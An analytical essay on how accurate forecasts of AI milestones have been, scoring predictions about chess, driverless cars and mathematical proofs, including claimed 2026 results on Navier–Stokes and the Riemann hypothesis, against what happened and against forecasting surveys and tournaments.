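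On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* claimed to prove both breakdown statements. Its solution is a vortex that spirals inward, stretching and speeding up, while its total energy stays finite. Almost any flow can satisfy the equation if the force $f$ is defined as whatever the equation leaves over. The proof is difficult because $f$ must stay smooth while the speed grows without limit, so very large terms have to cancel almost exactly.

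The conditions favoured the system. About 10,000 copies of the model worked at once, and they reached the solution 88 hours after the effort began. After some copies solved a related problem on the Euler equations for fluids without viscosity, researchers moved more of them to Navier–Stokes and later passed useful results between the groups. These conditions don't affect whether a proof is correct, but they matter for a forecast about AI working alone or at a given cost.

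A leak is also hard to exclude. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had worked on closely related problems for nearly a year, partly with OpenAI's Codex tool. OpenAI began its effort after hearing a rumour that turned out to be about them. The company says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, but that it cannot rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products improved its models. The model cannot simply have copied the pair's result, because they had proved breakdown for the Euler equations with an outside force and OpenAI's Euler result had no such force.

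The Clay Institute's wording allows the outside force, though relying on it could look like a technicality because people also want to know whether a fluid can break down with nothing pushing it. On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster claimed such a breakdown in a 79-page paper. When Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported the claim, nobody outside their team had checked it, and they had not yet released a numerical certificate on which the proof depends.

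GPT-6 Astra translated OpenAI's Navier-Stokes proof into Lean in 17 hours. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reported that the proof had not yet been independently verified. Two weeks later, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believed the 166-page proof was technically correct but had learned very little from it. Their belief is weaker evidence than a completed review, and the Clay Institute has not accepted the result.

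### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. They include claimed proofs of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis and of the unique games conjecture, a central question in theoretical computer science. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant.

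If each family answered one problem, the model solved about one in eleven. The true share could be higher, since OpenAI left out lesser results, or lower, if some of the proofs fail. Publishing the number of attempts is still better than announcing only successes. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*, an advisory group of mathematicians had urged AI companies to disclose their models, prompts and computing costs. OpenAI gave cost estimates but did not publish the prompts or the model's name.

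Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after release because of a sign error, and revised 14 others. Lean versions existed for about 42% of the main results. The hundreds of claims in the release therefore differ in how far they have been verified, and the advisory group has not endorsed them. For a forecast, only the claims that outsiders have checked should count.

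Another way to avoid the selection problem is to set problems with unpublished solutions, as the protein-prediction assessors did. Adamczewski and Bloom describe First Proof, a project in which mathematicians contributed problems they had solved in their own research. In its second round, four AI systems attempted ten problems. Referees, who did not know which system had written which proof, gave at least one passing grade on seven of the problems. But all ten were known to have short proofs, so they were probably easier than Bloom's.

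### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859, states that all zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. The function is closely tied to the prime numbers. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof that he had developed with Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had earlier reported that Claude tried and failed to resolve the hypothesis but improved a related result.

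The new proof runs to about 17 million lines of Lean, too many for anyone to read. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organizations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified it within a day. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved the library's own statement of the hypothesis. This matters because the statement predates the proof and was described in Loeffler and Stoll's *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that the mathematician Michael Rubinstein repeated the checks and found no errors.

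Days later, Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) reported that nobody outside the team had yet confirmed that the formal statement matched the real problem. The joint statement of 21 November contradicts this, and the specific checks it describes make the certification more believable. The Hindustan Times article also quotes the Oxford mathematician James Maynard as 98 or 99% certain that the proof is correct.

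It is less clear how much of the credit belongs to AI. Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version that he understood. After that, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced me". He says he does not yet understand the whole argument. The Clay Institute requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance before it considers a prize. No journal had published a readable account by December 2026, so the institute cannot award the prize before December 2028.

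### Which forecasts have resolved?

| Forecaster | Date | Forecast | Position in December 2026 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers in Grace's survey (median) | 2016 | AI routinely finds and proves publishable theorems by about 2059 | Not shown | Still open |
| Researchers in Grace's survey (median) | 2023 | The same by about 2045 | Not shown | Still open |
| Researchers in Grace's survey (median) | 2023 | AI solves a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium problem, by about 2050 | Met on most readings | About 24 years too late |
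| Epoch AI | Before the 2026 results above | AI "soon" solves problems that no human has | Happened | Too vague to score |

The 2050 forecast looks like the largest miss in mathematics. If any famous old problem counts, Astra met the milestone by disproving Erdős's 1931 conjecture without human help, in a proof that passed the Lean checker. If it must be a Millennium problem but a human partner is allowed, the Riemann proof would count. If AI must solve a Millennium problem largely by itself, the verdict depends on a fuller review of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. Requiring the Clay prize would mean waiting at least two more years. Even if the milestone isn't met until 2028, the forecast will have been more than 20 years too late.

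The easy-benchmark explanation accounts for the false announcement of October 2025 and perhaps for some of the obscure problems. It is a weak explanation for problems that specialists had attacked for decades, which may instead have been easier than the specialists thought. Alpöge seems to think this about his own result, since he has argued that the Riemann hypothesis "should be easy".

The forecasts about publishable theorems remain open because they involve a different task. Adamczewski and Bloom say that a human solution to any of their 68 problems would merit a paper in a high-level journal, so AI has already proved theorems of that standard. But Erdős chose the questions, and Astra's success rate in the official test was 3%, too low to call routine. Adamczewski and Bloom also quote Daniel Litt, who finds that discovering what to prove is often much harder than proving it.

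## Chess and driverless cars, where forecasts came too early

In Go, protein structure and open mathematics, most of the large misses were milestones that arrived before the forecast date. But people retell those cases because they were surprising, so we can't conclude from them that forecasters usually predict dates that are too late. Forecasters also named dates for a computer chess champion and for driverless cars, and many of those dates passed without the milestone being reached. Neither milestone had a test set that a system could exploit, since a chess program has to beat an opponent and a car has to cope with whatever is on the road.

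### Simon and Newell's ten years

On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, gave a speech at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. He had written it with his colleague Allen Newell, and a journal printed it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). Simon gave four forecasts, all reproduced in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020). The first was that within ten years a computer would be "the world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it from competition".

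IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½ in May 1997, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*. Simon's forecast was therefore about 29½ years too early. A one-point margin over six games is weak evidence that Deep Blue was the better player, but a later date for the milestone would make Simon's error larger.

Simon had no trend in chess programs to extend. The first full working one dates from 1958, the year after his speech, according to a history by Tony Marsland in a book with a preface by Thompson (1990). Simon's main evidence was a program that he, Newell and J. C. Shaw had written to prove theorems using rules of thumb. He warned his audience that there were still very few such programs. But he thought they were beginning to explain how people solve loosely defined problems, and he expected success at chess to follow from that.

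Simon never disowned the forecast. When the computer scientist William Rapaport asked him by email for its source, he replied that the four predictions were "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and that he would make them again (Rapaport and Simon, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, 1998). Elsewhere he put his error at a factor of four, according to the encyclopedia entry *A Prediction Ahead of its Time*. That is fair, since he predicted ten years and it took forty, but anyone who had planned around 1967 would still have been about thirty years early.

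The second forecast in the speech was that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem, also within ten years. Some computer proof from the following decades might qualify, depending on what counts as important, but AI's solutions to open problems in 2026 came almost sixty years after the deadline. The researchers surveyed in 2023 made the opposite error, predicting similar milestones in mathematics more than twenty years too late.

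### Forecasts nearer the match

In August 1968 David Levy, then the Scottish chess champion, beat John McCarthy in a friendly game at a conference party. McCarthy said that a program would beat Levy within ten years. Levy offered to bet £500 that none would, and McCarthy and their host, Donald Michie, took half each, as Levy recalls in *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982). Levy won the bet in Toronto in 1978 by beating the program CHESS 4.7, according to the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*. He lost to the program Deep Thought, four games to none, in December 1989.

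At the 2012 panel where the audience voted on Go, Ken Thompson recalled that participants at a world computer chess championship around 1980 had predicted when a program would beat the human champion. He said everyone except him had been far too optimistic. His own prediction was 2011, which was fourteen years too late. He didn't give the others' dates, so nobody can score their forecasts.

In 1989 Levy asked 43 computer scientists and strong players the same question at the championship in Edmonton. The results appear in a book he wrote with Monty Newborn, and Phelps and Whitley (1993) repeat them in *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?*, an online discussion among chess players. Deep Blue's win settles all the forecasts below except McCarthy and Michie's, which Levy's own defeat settles.

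| Forecaster | Date | Forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell | November 1957 | Computer champion within ten years | About 29½ years too early |
| McCarthy and Michie | August 1968 | A program beats Levy within ten years | About 11 years too early |
| Ken Thompson | Around 1980 | 2011 | 14 years too late |
| Levy, from past ratings | 1986 | 1994 | 3 years too early |
| Edmonton poll (median) | 1989 | About 2000 | 3 years too late |
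| Feng-Hsiung Hsu | 1989 | 1994 | 3 years too early |
| Levy, in the poll | 1989 | 2014 | 17 years too late |
| Tony Marsland | 1991 | Champion loses a 12-game match within 25 years | None, though the match had six games |
| Robert Hyatt | March 1993 | 2010 to 2020 | 13 to 23 years too late |

The early forecasts were too optimistic, but from 1980 onwards the largest errors were pessimistic. Some developers were still optimistic, including those of Deep Thought, who said around 1989 that the world title was three years away, according to *Computer Chess*, a short history. Kasparov easily beat their machine that year.

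Two of the pessimists had built strong programs themselves. In a 1990 foreword, Jonathan Schaeffer and Marsland wrote that beating Kasparov might take "a few years". A year later, Schaeffer argued that conventional methods would be inadequate for a match against the champion "for a long time to come", in a statement published beside Marsland's in *The Current and Future Role of Chess in Artificial Intelligence* (Levinson, Hsu and colleagues, 1991). He wrote that it was still easy to set up a position that a program did not understand, even on a machine a thousand times faster.

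Hyatt, who wrote the program Cray Blitz, moved his forecast from 2000 to the 2010s after two years of trying to fix one weakness in his program. It couldn't search far enough ahead to judge an isolated passed pawn, which has no enemy pawns in its way and no friendly pawn that can support it. Such a pawn wins some games and loses others, and Hyatt could usually tell which it would do. He conceded that Deep Blue's tactics would be nearly overwhelming if it could look fourteen moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately.

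Schaeffer and Hyatt were right about the flaws but wrong to assume that programmers had to fix them before a program could win. KataGo's blind spots are a similar case in Go.

### What the ratings implied

In 1986, Levy forecast a date from a graph of programs' ratings between 1967 and 1985, and he was off by three years. In 1989 he relied on his own judgement instead, and his date was seventeen years too late. His later forecast of 2035 for Go was also too late. Winning his bet against the optimists may have made him too confident in betting against machines.

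Chess was a good subject for trend extrapolation because progress was regular. AI Impacts examined the best program's rating at the end of each year from 1984 to 2018, using lists from a Swedish association that plays programs against one another on standard hardware. It found no jump equal to ten or more years of ordinary progress. The most notable jump, in 2008, equaled four years of progress and coincided with faster test computers and a strong new program. Extrapolating from these lists could not have given the exact date of Deep Blue's win, because Deep Blue used special chess chips.

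A rough calculation shows why progress was so regular. Programs look ahead a certain number of plies, a ply being one move by one side. Richard Title, in the 1993 discussion, put an extra ply at about 200 rating points. An efficient search needs roughly six times as much computing for each extra ply, so if computing speed doubles every $d$ years, a program closes a gap of $G$ points in about

$$\frac{G}{200} \times d\log_2 6 \ \text{years}.$$

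Hyatt thought Kasparov was no more than 200 to 300 points above the best programs. Closing the gap would take 3.9 years if it was 200 points and the doubling time was 18 months, or 7.8 years if it was 300 points and the doubling time was two years. Counting from March 1993, a program would have drawn level between early 1997 and the end of 2000.

Such a calculation is easy to choose after the fact, and an extra ply may be worth less to a program that already looks far ahead. But both the gap and the value of a ply came from the discussion in which Hyatt predicted 2010 to 2020. Simon could not have made this calculation in 1957, because there were no ratings to extend. The availability of ratings probably explains more of the difference between his error and Levy's in 1986 than either man's temperament does.

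### An easier test that took longer

Chess also fits one form of the easy-benchmark explanation unusually well, because it had stood in for general intelligence much as the Winograd pronouns stood in for common sense. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied old AI forecasts for the funder Open Philanthropy, quotes a history according to which the first AI researchers believed that understanding great chess playing would reveal the core of human intelligence. Deep Blue won mainly by searching huge numbers of positions, and it could do nothing but play chess.

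Simon forecast a champion chess program by 1967, but it arrived thirty years after that, so a milestone with a narrow score can still be forecast too early. He thought chess would need a theory of human problem solving and that researchers nearly had one. He was wrong on both counts, and the second mistake affected the date much more. A forecaster who overestimates what a test demands can still predict too early a date by overestimating researchers' current abilities even more.

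### Promises of driverless cars

Between 2012 and 2019, companies announced many dates for driverless cars. Google co-founder Sergey Brin announced one at the signing of California's law on testing such cars.

| Forecaster | Date | Promise | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google | September 2012 | Ordinary people can use driverless cars within five years | Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020 | About 3 years too early |
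| Ford | August 2016 | A car with no steering wheel or pedals in a ride service in 2021 | Ford gave up its driverless venture in 2022 | Nearly 5 years so far |
| General Motors | November 2017 | Driverless taxis in dense cities in 2019 | Paid rides in part of San Francisco from 2022; the company stopped funding them in 2024 | About 2½ years too early |
| Elon Musk, Tesla | 2019 | Over a million robotaxis on the road the next year | Tesla still had very few in 2026 | Nearly 6 years so far |

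Brin's forecast is the hardest to score. In October 2015 Google let a blind man named Steve Mahan ride alone through Austin in one of its cars. The forecast came true in three years if one such ride is enough, but it took eight if Brin meant a service that anyone could call, and even then the service covered only part of one metropolitan area.

Musk's forecast is the easiest to score because he gave a number. He expected a software update to turn cars that customers already owned into robotaxis. A reader quotes the forecast in a comment under an Electrek article (2026). The article itself reports that most Tesla rides still had a safety driver in May 2026. Tesla also aimed to open in seven more cities by the end of June, and in mid-May it had not yet opened in five of them. Another Electrek article reports about 44 autonomous Tesla cars in Austin.

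### Driverless service in late 2026

Waymo, which began as Google's driverless-car project, runs the largest driverless service in the United States. On 1 September 2026 it was carrying public riders in 14 cities, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Invites Riders in 3 New Cities! Now In 14* (2026), but it did not cover all of any city. It lets riders in gradually, and opened its service to everyone in Tampa and San Diego, two of the 14, only on 14 October, according to its blog (Waymo, 2026). In Las Vegas its cars served 24 square miles. In late October it announced nearly 250 square miles of new territory across five other cities, and it hopes to carry its first riders in Toronto in 2028.

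Waymo's fleet is small for a service of this reach. EVMagz reports that Waymo listed 3,067 robotaxis in a December 2025 filing with the US road-safety regulator, and Electrek put the number at about 3,000 in 2026. The million robotaxis Musk forecast would be more than 300 times as many. Rivals have made less progress. Amazon's Zoox was still expanding pilot areas in Las Vegas and San Francisco in spring 2026, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*.

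The law is part of the reason driverless taxis have been delayed. Vital City's *Where's Waymo?* explains that New York, Massachusetts and New Jersey require a human safety operator behind the wheel. Waymo's permits to test in New York City expired in March 2026. A program could play a Go match without a state's permission, but a forecast of a driverless taxi service has to account for legislation as well as engineering.

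### Why the cars were late

Safety is the most convincing reason. Waymo reports that over 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, its cars were in 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have been, a reduction of 82%. Those figures imply how often human drivers have such crashes:

$$\frac{841}{0.82} \approx 1{,}026 \text{ crashes}, \qquad \frac{270 \text{ million miles}}{1{,}026} \approx 263{,}000 \text{ miles per crash}.$$

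A driverless taxi has to be far more reliable than AlphaGo or AlphaFold 2 had to be. AlphaGo met its milestone despite losing one of its five games against Lee Sedol, and most people would have called AlphaFold 2 a success even if one prediction in ten had been useless. A car that only matches human drivers completes more than 50,000 five-mile rides for each injury crash. No city would allow a taxi that failed badly on one ride in a thousand, even though it would look nearly finished in a demonstration.

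The situations that cause crashes are also rare, so a company learns about them slowly. Suppose a car drives $n$ miles without a crash of some kind that human drivers have at a rate of $r$ per mile. To be 95% confident that the car's rate is lower, the company needs

$$e^{-rn} \leq 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n \geq \frac{3}{r}.$$

The required distance is about 800,000 miles for injury crashes. For deaths, which occur a little more than once per 100 million miles on American roads, it is roughly 250 million miles, nearly as many as in Waymo's whole analysis. A death during those miles would raise the requirement. Waymo may also have to repeat much of this work when it changes the software or moves to a city with different streets.

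Waymo produced its own safety figures, which cover five metropolitan areas where it had chosen to operate. They support the claim that its cars are now safer than human drivers in those areas, but they don't show how the cars would do in places Waymo has avoided. Musk's forecast depended on those places too.

Another possible reason is that driverless cars lacked an easy way to practice. A Go program can play millions of games against itself, and the rules determine who won. Car companies use simulators, but these contain only the kinds of surprise that someone has built in or recorded. This surely slowed the companies down, but it cannot explain the direction of forecast errors in general. AlphaFold 2 arrived early even though it could not learn by playing against itself. Chess allows unlimited practice with clear results, but a computer became champion thirty years later than Simon predicted.

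The car forecasters also had a commercial interest in optimism. A carmaker that promises robotaxis soon may attract investors and engineers, and it faces little penalty for being late. Musk's forecast was so far off that it is hard to explain as an honest mistake. But all four car forecasts come from companies developing the technology, so they are no evidence of how accurate outsiders would have been. Forecasters can also make this error without self-interest. McCarthy bet £250 of his own money on a chess forecast that was eleven years too early.

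The Go and car forecasts differ most clearly in their milestones, and this accounts for much of the apparent difference in speed between the two fields. Coulom and Levy were predicting a first success against the best players, while the car companies promised a service that would work for the public day after day. Cars met the Go standard in October 2015, when Mahan rode alone. A Go program held to the car standard would almost never make a disastrous mistake against any opponent, and the attacks on KataGo show that Go programs still fall short of that. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Go, because researchers train their attackers to find a program's weaknesses, whereas other drivers rarely try to make a taxi crash.

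### Choosing which forecasts to count

Simon's forecast is famous because it failed so badly, and Levy's forecast of 2035 is memorable because AlphaGo appeared so soon afterwards. Both misses make better stories than a forecast that was off by two years. Choosing some milestones that arrived later than forecast, to balance those that arrived earlier, makes the set of cases more varied but doesn't show what share of forecasts were too early.

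Retelling also exaggerates the errors. Muehlhauser found that some of the best-known optimistic forecasts read differently in context. In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be capable within twenty years of "any work that a man can do", but in the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in jobs that need flexible handling of rough surroundings. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it. The 1957 chess forecast can be confirmed, since its wording and deadline are both in print.

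A systematic search of the literature reduces the problem. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 predictions that two researchers had collected this way, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. The most common forecast was 15 to 25 years ahead, and experts did no better than anyone else. But general human-level AI has no agreed test, and forecasts of it are little help in judging forecasts of a chess match. Two of the five case studies in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) involved forecasts that the researchers judged surprisingly accurate, or surprisingly good given what people knew. They concluded that models generally beat expert judgement, which is consistent with Levy's two chess forecasts.

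Forecasts for milestones with no exploitable benchmark can be too early as well as too late. Simon, McCarthy and the car companies gave dates for chess and driverless cars that were too early, and the Hypermind forecasts for adversarial CIFAR-10 were also too optimistic. Knowing that a test is hard to exploit therefore does not tell a forecaster whether to move a date earlier or later. The Go and chess cases suggest looking for a measured trend, and the driverless car case suggests asking how often a system can fail and still count as a success. These cases cannot show how common each kind of error is. Measuring that would require the same people to forecast a list of milestones fixed before any of the outcomes were known.

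## Surveys and tournaments, with milestones sorted by kind of test

Several surveys and tournaments have each asked one group of people to forecast many milestones. If the easy-benchmark explanation is right, these people should have been too pessimistic about scores on static test sets, and roughly right or too optimistic about everything else. If they instead expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, they should have been too pessimistic about both.

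### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It asked 89 superforecasters and 80 experts about threats to humanity and about related nearer-term events. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

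Four of those questions allow a direct comparison. Three were about static test sets: MATH and MMLU, which the Hypermind contest also used, and QuALITY, a multiple-choice test on long passages of text. The fourth was about when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group assigned to what happened. The table lists these probabilities and the resulting penalties in bits.

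| Outcome | Kind of test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY score | Static test set | 20.1% (2.3 bits) | 43.5% (1.2 bits) |
| MATH score | Static test set | 9.3% (3.4 bits) | 21.4% (2.2 bits) |
| MMLU score | Static test set | 7.2% (3.8 bits) | 25.0% (2.0 bits) |
| IMO gold by 2025 | Fresh problems | 2.3% (5.4 bits) | 8.6% (3.5 bits) |

Superforecasters and experts both missed the olympiad by more than they missed any of the test sets, whereas the easy-benchmark explanation predicts larger misses on the test sets. The superforecasters' average penalty was 3.2 bits on the test sets and 5.4 bits on the olympiad. The experts' average was 1.8 bits on the test sets and 3.5 bits on the olympiad.

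The percentages aren't perfectly comparable. An AI either wins gold by a given year or doesn't, but a test score can take many values, so its probability depends on how wide a range counts as a match. A narrow range would make the test scores look more surprising than they were, so correcting for it would widen the gap.

A more serious problem is that the olympiad was a single event with a close result. The winning systems scored exactly the cutoff, in a year with only one hard problem. If they had scored one point lower, the superforecasters' penalty would have been 0.03 bits, and the comparison would have favoured the easy-benchmark explanation. That would have been misleading, since companies reported perfect scores a year later.

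The experts gave the test-set results between two and three and a half times as much probability as the superforecasters did, and the olympiad gold almost four times as much. If the experts had done better because they knew the tests were flawed, their advantage should have shrunk on the olympiad. It looks more as if they expected faster progress in general. Even so, their 8.6% for the olympiad gold was almost the same as the 8% Christiano had published a few months earlier.

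Sarma and colleagues describe a similar difference in Steinhardt's forecasting project. Machine-learning researchers were better calibrated by the project's second year, while superforecasters kept underestimating the scores. But across all 38 questions in the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple formula that extended the current trend, partly because many questions were about quantities that change slowly.

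The same superforecasters and experts were too optimistic about two other technologies. For hydrogen made with renewable electricity, the superforecasters' median forecast of the 2024 price was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to remove at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air that year as they actually removed. Neither quantity has a test set to exploit, so forecasters can also be far too optimistic when there isn't one.

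### Thirty-two milestones from 2016

Katja Grace's 2016 survey covers many more milestones. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported answers from 352 machine-learning researchers. Each researcher received a random subset of the questions, according to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), so some medians come from very few people. For the question wording that produced the dates below, only 12 researchers answered about StarCraft and 18 about the Putnam.

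The researchers forecast when each of 32 tasks would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year if it chose to. In 2023, Alexander judged which tasks AI had achieved. The table uses his medians and verdicts for every milestone he thought had happened or that was due by then, and adds two others: Go with no more practice than a human gets, and the Putnam, which Axiom Math's program completed in December 2025.

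"Known answers" means researchers can score the task against recorded answers. "Fresh inputs" means they can check it on new cases, and "human judgement" means people decide whether the result is good enough.

| Milestone | Kind of test | Median forecast | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group unfamiliar objects into classes | Known answers | Mid-2020 | 2021 | About ½ year too early |
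| Answer factual questions better than an expert | Known answers | 2021 | 2022 | 1 year too early |
| Transcribe speech as well as a human | Known answers | 2026 | 2022 | 4 years too late |
| Learn to sort very long lists | Fresh inputs | 2021 | 2022 | 1 year too early |
| Write a sorting program in Python | Fresh inputs | 2026 | 2021 | 5 years too late |
| Match the best Putnam contestants | Fresh problems | 2051 | December 2025 | About 25 years too late |
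| Recreate a filmed scene from a new angle | Human judgement | 2026 | 2021 | 5 years too late |
| Answer open-ended factual questions | Human judgement | 2026 | 2022 | 4 years too late |
| Answer questions with no definite answer | Human judgement | 2026 | 2022 | 4 years too late |
| Explain its moves in a computer game | Human judgement | 2026 | 2022 | 4 years too late |
| Write a school history essay | Human judgement | 2023 | 2023 | None |
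| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | Human judgement | 2023 | Not when judged in 2023 | Open |
| Provide phone banking | Human judgement | 2022 | Not by 2023 | At least 1 year too early |
| Win the World Series of Poker | Adversarial play | 2019 | 2019 | None |
| Beat the best StarCraft players | Adversarial play | 2020 | Not by 2023 | At least 3 years too early |
| Beat the best Go players after about 50,000 games | Adversarial play | Mid-2024 | Not by 2023 | Open |
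| Beat the best Angry Birds players | Solo game | 2020 | Not by 2023 | At least 3 years too early |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes | Solo game | 2021 | Not by 2023 | At least 2 years too early |
| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | Physical task | Mid-2021 | Not by 2023 | At least 1½ years too early |

The forecast errors for milestones with known answers are not unusual. Two of the three forecasts were slightly too early, and the third was four years too late. The largest error by far is for the Putnam, whose problems are new each year. Researchers' forecasts were also four or five years too late for several tasks that people judge by looking at the result.

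The games fit the easy-benchmark explanation better, because none of their median dates was too late. Levermore (2023), who scored the same survey, concluded that AI had progressed faster than researchers expected at text and coding, and more slowly at games and robotics. But the games may have lagged because laboratories lost interest in them. The surveyed researchers gave a 90% chance that a program able to beat people at Angry Birds would be feasible within six years, but none had appeared by then. In a discussion of his results, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, Levermore suggested that no laboratory had seriously tried to build one.

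He also made a rough guess that, if they had tried a year earlier, leading laboratories would have had a 40–50% chance of achieving two of these four tasks: Angry Birds, the Atari challenge, folding laundry, and Go with limited practice. The researchers had forecast when tasks would be feasible, so counting only public achievements makes their dates look too early.

The table has the opposite bias for the later dates. A milestone expected in 2026 could count as achieved in 2023 only if it came early. We can avoid this problem by looking only at the 11 of the 32 milestones that had a median date of 2023 or before. Five had happened and six hadn't, about what we should expect from median forecasts.

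Both of the known-answer milestones among these eleven had happened, compared with three of the other nine. This difference is in the direction that the easy-benchmark explanation predicts. But if chance alone had decided which five of the eleven happened, both known-answer milestones would have been among them with a probability of

$$\frac{5}{11}\times\frac{4}{10} \approx 18\%.$$

Levermore found no general bias either. He estimated that the researchers expected about nine of the 32 milestones to have happened by February 2023, and he judged that ten had. Their Brier score was 0.21, compared with 0.25 for always saying 50%. The score would have worsened to about 0.26 if every forecast had been one and a half times as distant, and to 0.29 if every forecast had been closer by the same factor.

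### Where the judges disagreed

Alexander and Levermore disagreed about whether AI had met the school essay milestone. Alexander counted it as achieved in 2023, which makes the forecast exactly right. Levermore could not find an essay written entirely by ChatGPT that had earned high marks, and he cited a teacher who had given two ChatGPT history essays 9 out of 20 or less. He calculated that counting the milestone as achieved would raise the researchers' Brier score to 0.24, barely better than saying 50% every time.

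The dispute over the Python program is about contamination. The task was to write quicksort, a standard sorting method, given only a description of a sorted list and some examples of lists being sorted by quicksort. OpenAI's Codex could write the program, but it had trained on public code that included quicksort. Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts thought language models therefore shouldn't count. Levermore replied that "given" referred to what the system receives when someone sets it the task, not to its training. On Stein-Perlman's reading, the apparent five-year miss is partly due to the test being easier for a model that had the answer in its training data.

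Levermore and Alexander each tested ChatGPT on the milestone of explaining game moves, but a system that writes fluently could pass either test without being able to explain how a real program chose its moves. Levermore asked it to imagine watching a program play the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, and he changed his verdict to "true" after it clearly described what the imaginary player was doing and why. Alexander had earlier asked it to explain its own chess moves, which it did until it began making impossible ones.

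A milestone without a static test set can still be easy to pass if the judge relies on an informal trial. Removing these two doubtful cases leaves four of the six milestones that Alexander thought had arrived early by 2023. Informal judging isn't a concern for the Putnam, because Axiom Math's program wrote its proofs in Lean.

The verdict on StarCraft could change in the other direction. Levermore first counted the milestone as achieved, then changed his mind when Alexander pointed out that AlphaStar had not beaten the very best players. Another participant argued that AlphaStar could have beaten them without its speed limits, which would make the milestone feasible as the survey defines it.

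### How the wording changed the dates

Some of the researchers gave the year by which a task had a 50% chance of being feasible, and others gave the probability that it would be feasible within a fixed number of years. The two groups' answers were often inconsistent. The first group's median estimate was that AI had a 50% chance of being able to write a top-forty song within ten years, but the second group's median probability for the same period was only 27.5%.

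Combining the answers differently also changes the errors. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) fitted a probability curve to each researcher's answers and combined the curves. For the poker milestone, this gives a date of mid-2021 instead of 2019, so a forecast that was exactly correct becomes about two years too late. Grace and colleagues' own paper gives 2026 for school essays, whereas Alexander's median is 2023.

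The Atari games show how much these choices can matter together. Alexander gives a median forecast of 2026 for beating the best human players without game-specific knowledge, and he judged that no program had done it by 2023. Zhang and colleagues put the 2016 forecast at late 2033 and count the milestone as achieved in March 2020, when DeepMind published the program Agent57. They therefore find a miss of more than thirteen years on a task with no answer key, while on Alexander's account it was still an open question whether the forecast had missed.

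An error of two or three years in the table is therefore too small to mean much. The wording is less likely to explain the Putnam error of about 25 years, although small changes to a question can greatly change forecasts of distant dates. For example, respondents to the same survey gave AI an even chance of outperforming humans at all tasks in 45 years, but put the automation of all human jobs at 120 years.

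### The later surveys

Zhang and colleagues repeated part of the survey in late 2019 with 296 researchers. To make the forecasts easier to score, they replaced "feasible" with "achieved and made public". Although this condition is stricter, the new dates were earlier for 13 of the 18 repeated milestones, and the Putnam date moved 29 years closer. Alexander reports that the Putnam median was 2027 by the 2022 survey. That was only a year or two too late, so researchers had corrected most of the error before any program succeeded.

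If anything, these researchers' forecasts for the period up to the start of 2022 were slightly too optimistic. Zhang and colleagues calculate that the 2016 respondents expected about four milestones by then, and two happened. The 2019 respondents expected 1.65, and one happened. Neither difference was statistically significant.

The 2022 forecasts were much worse. By Alexander's count, nine milestones happened earlier than the median forecast date, and none happened on time or later. Eight of the nine fell outside the researchers' 90% range. ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey and met five of the milestones, for which the median forecasts had been four to ten years.

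Most of those five were language tasks, but misjudging easy tests may not fully explain the errors. The researchers made similar errors about milestones that AI had already reached. These included the World Series of Poker, which has no test set to exploit, and the Python program, which they predicted for 2025, four years after Alexander's date.

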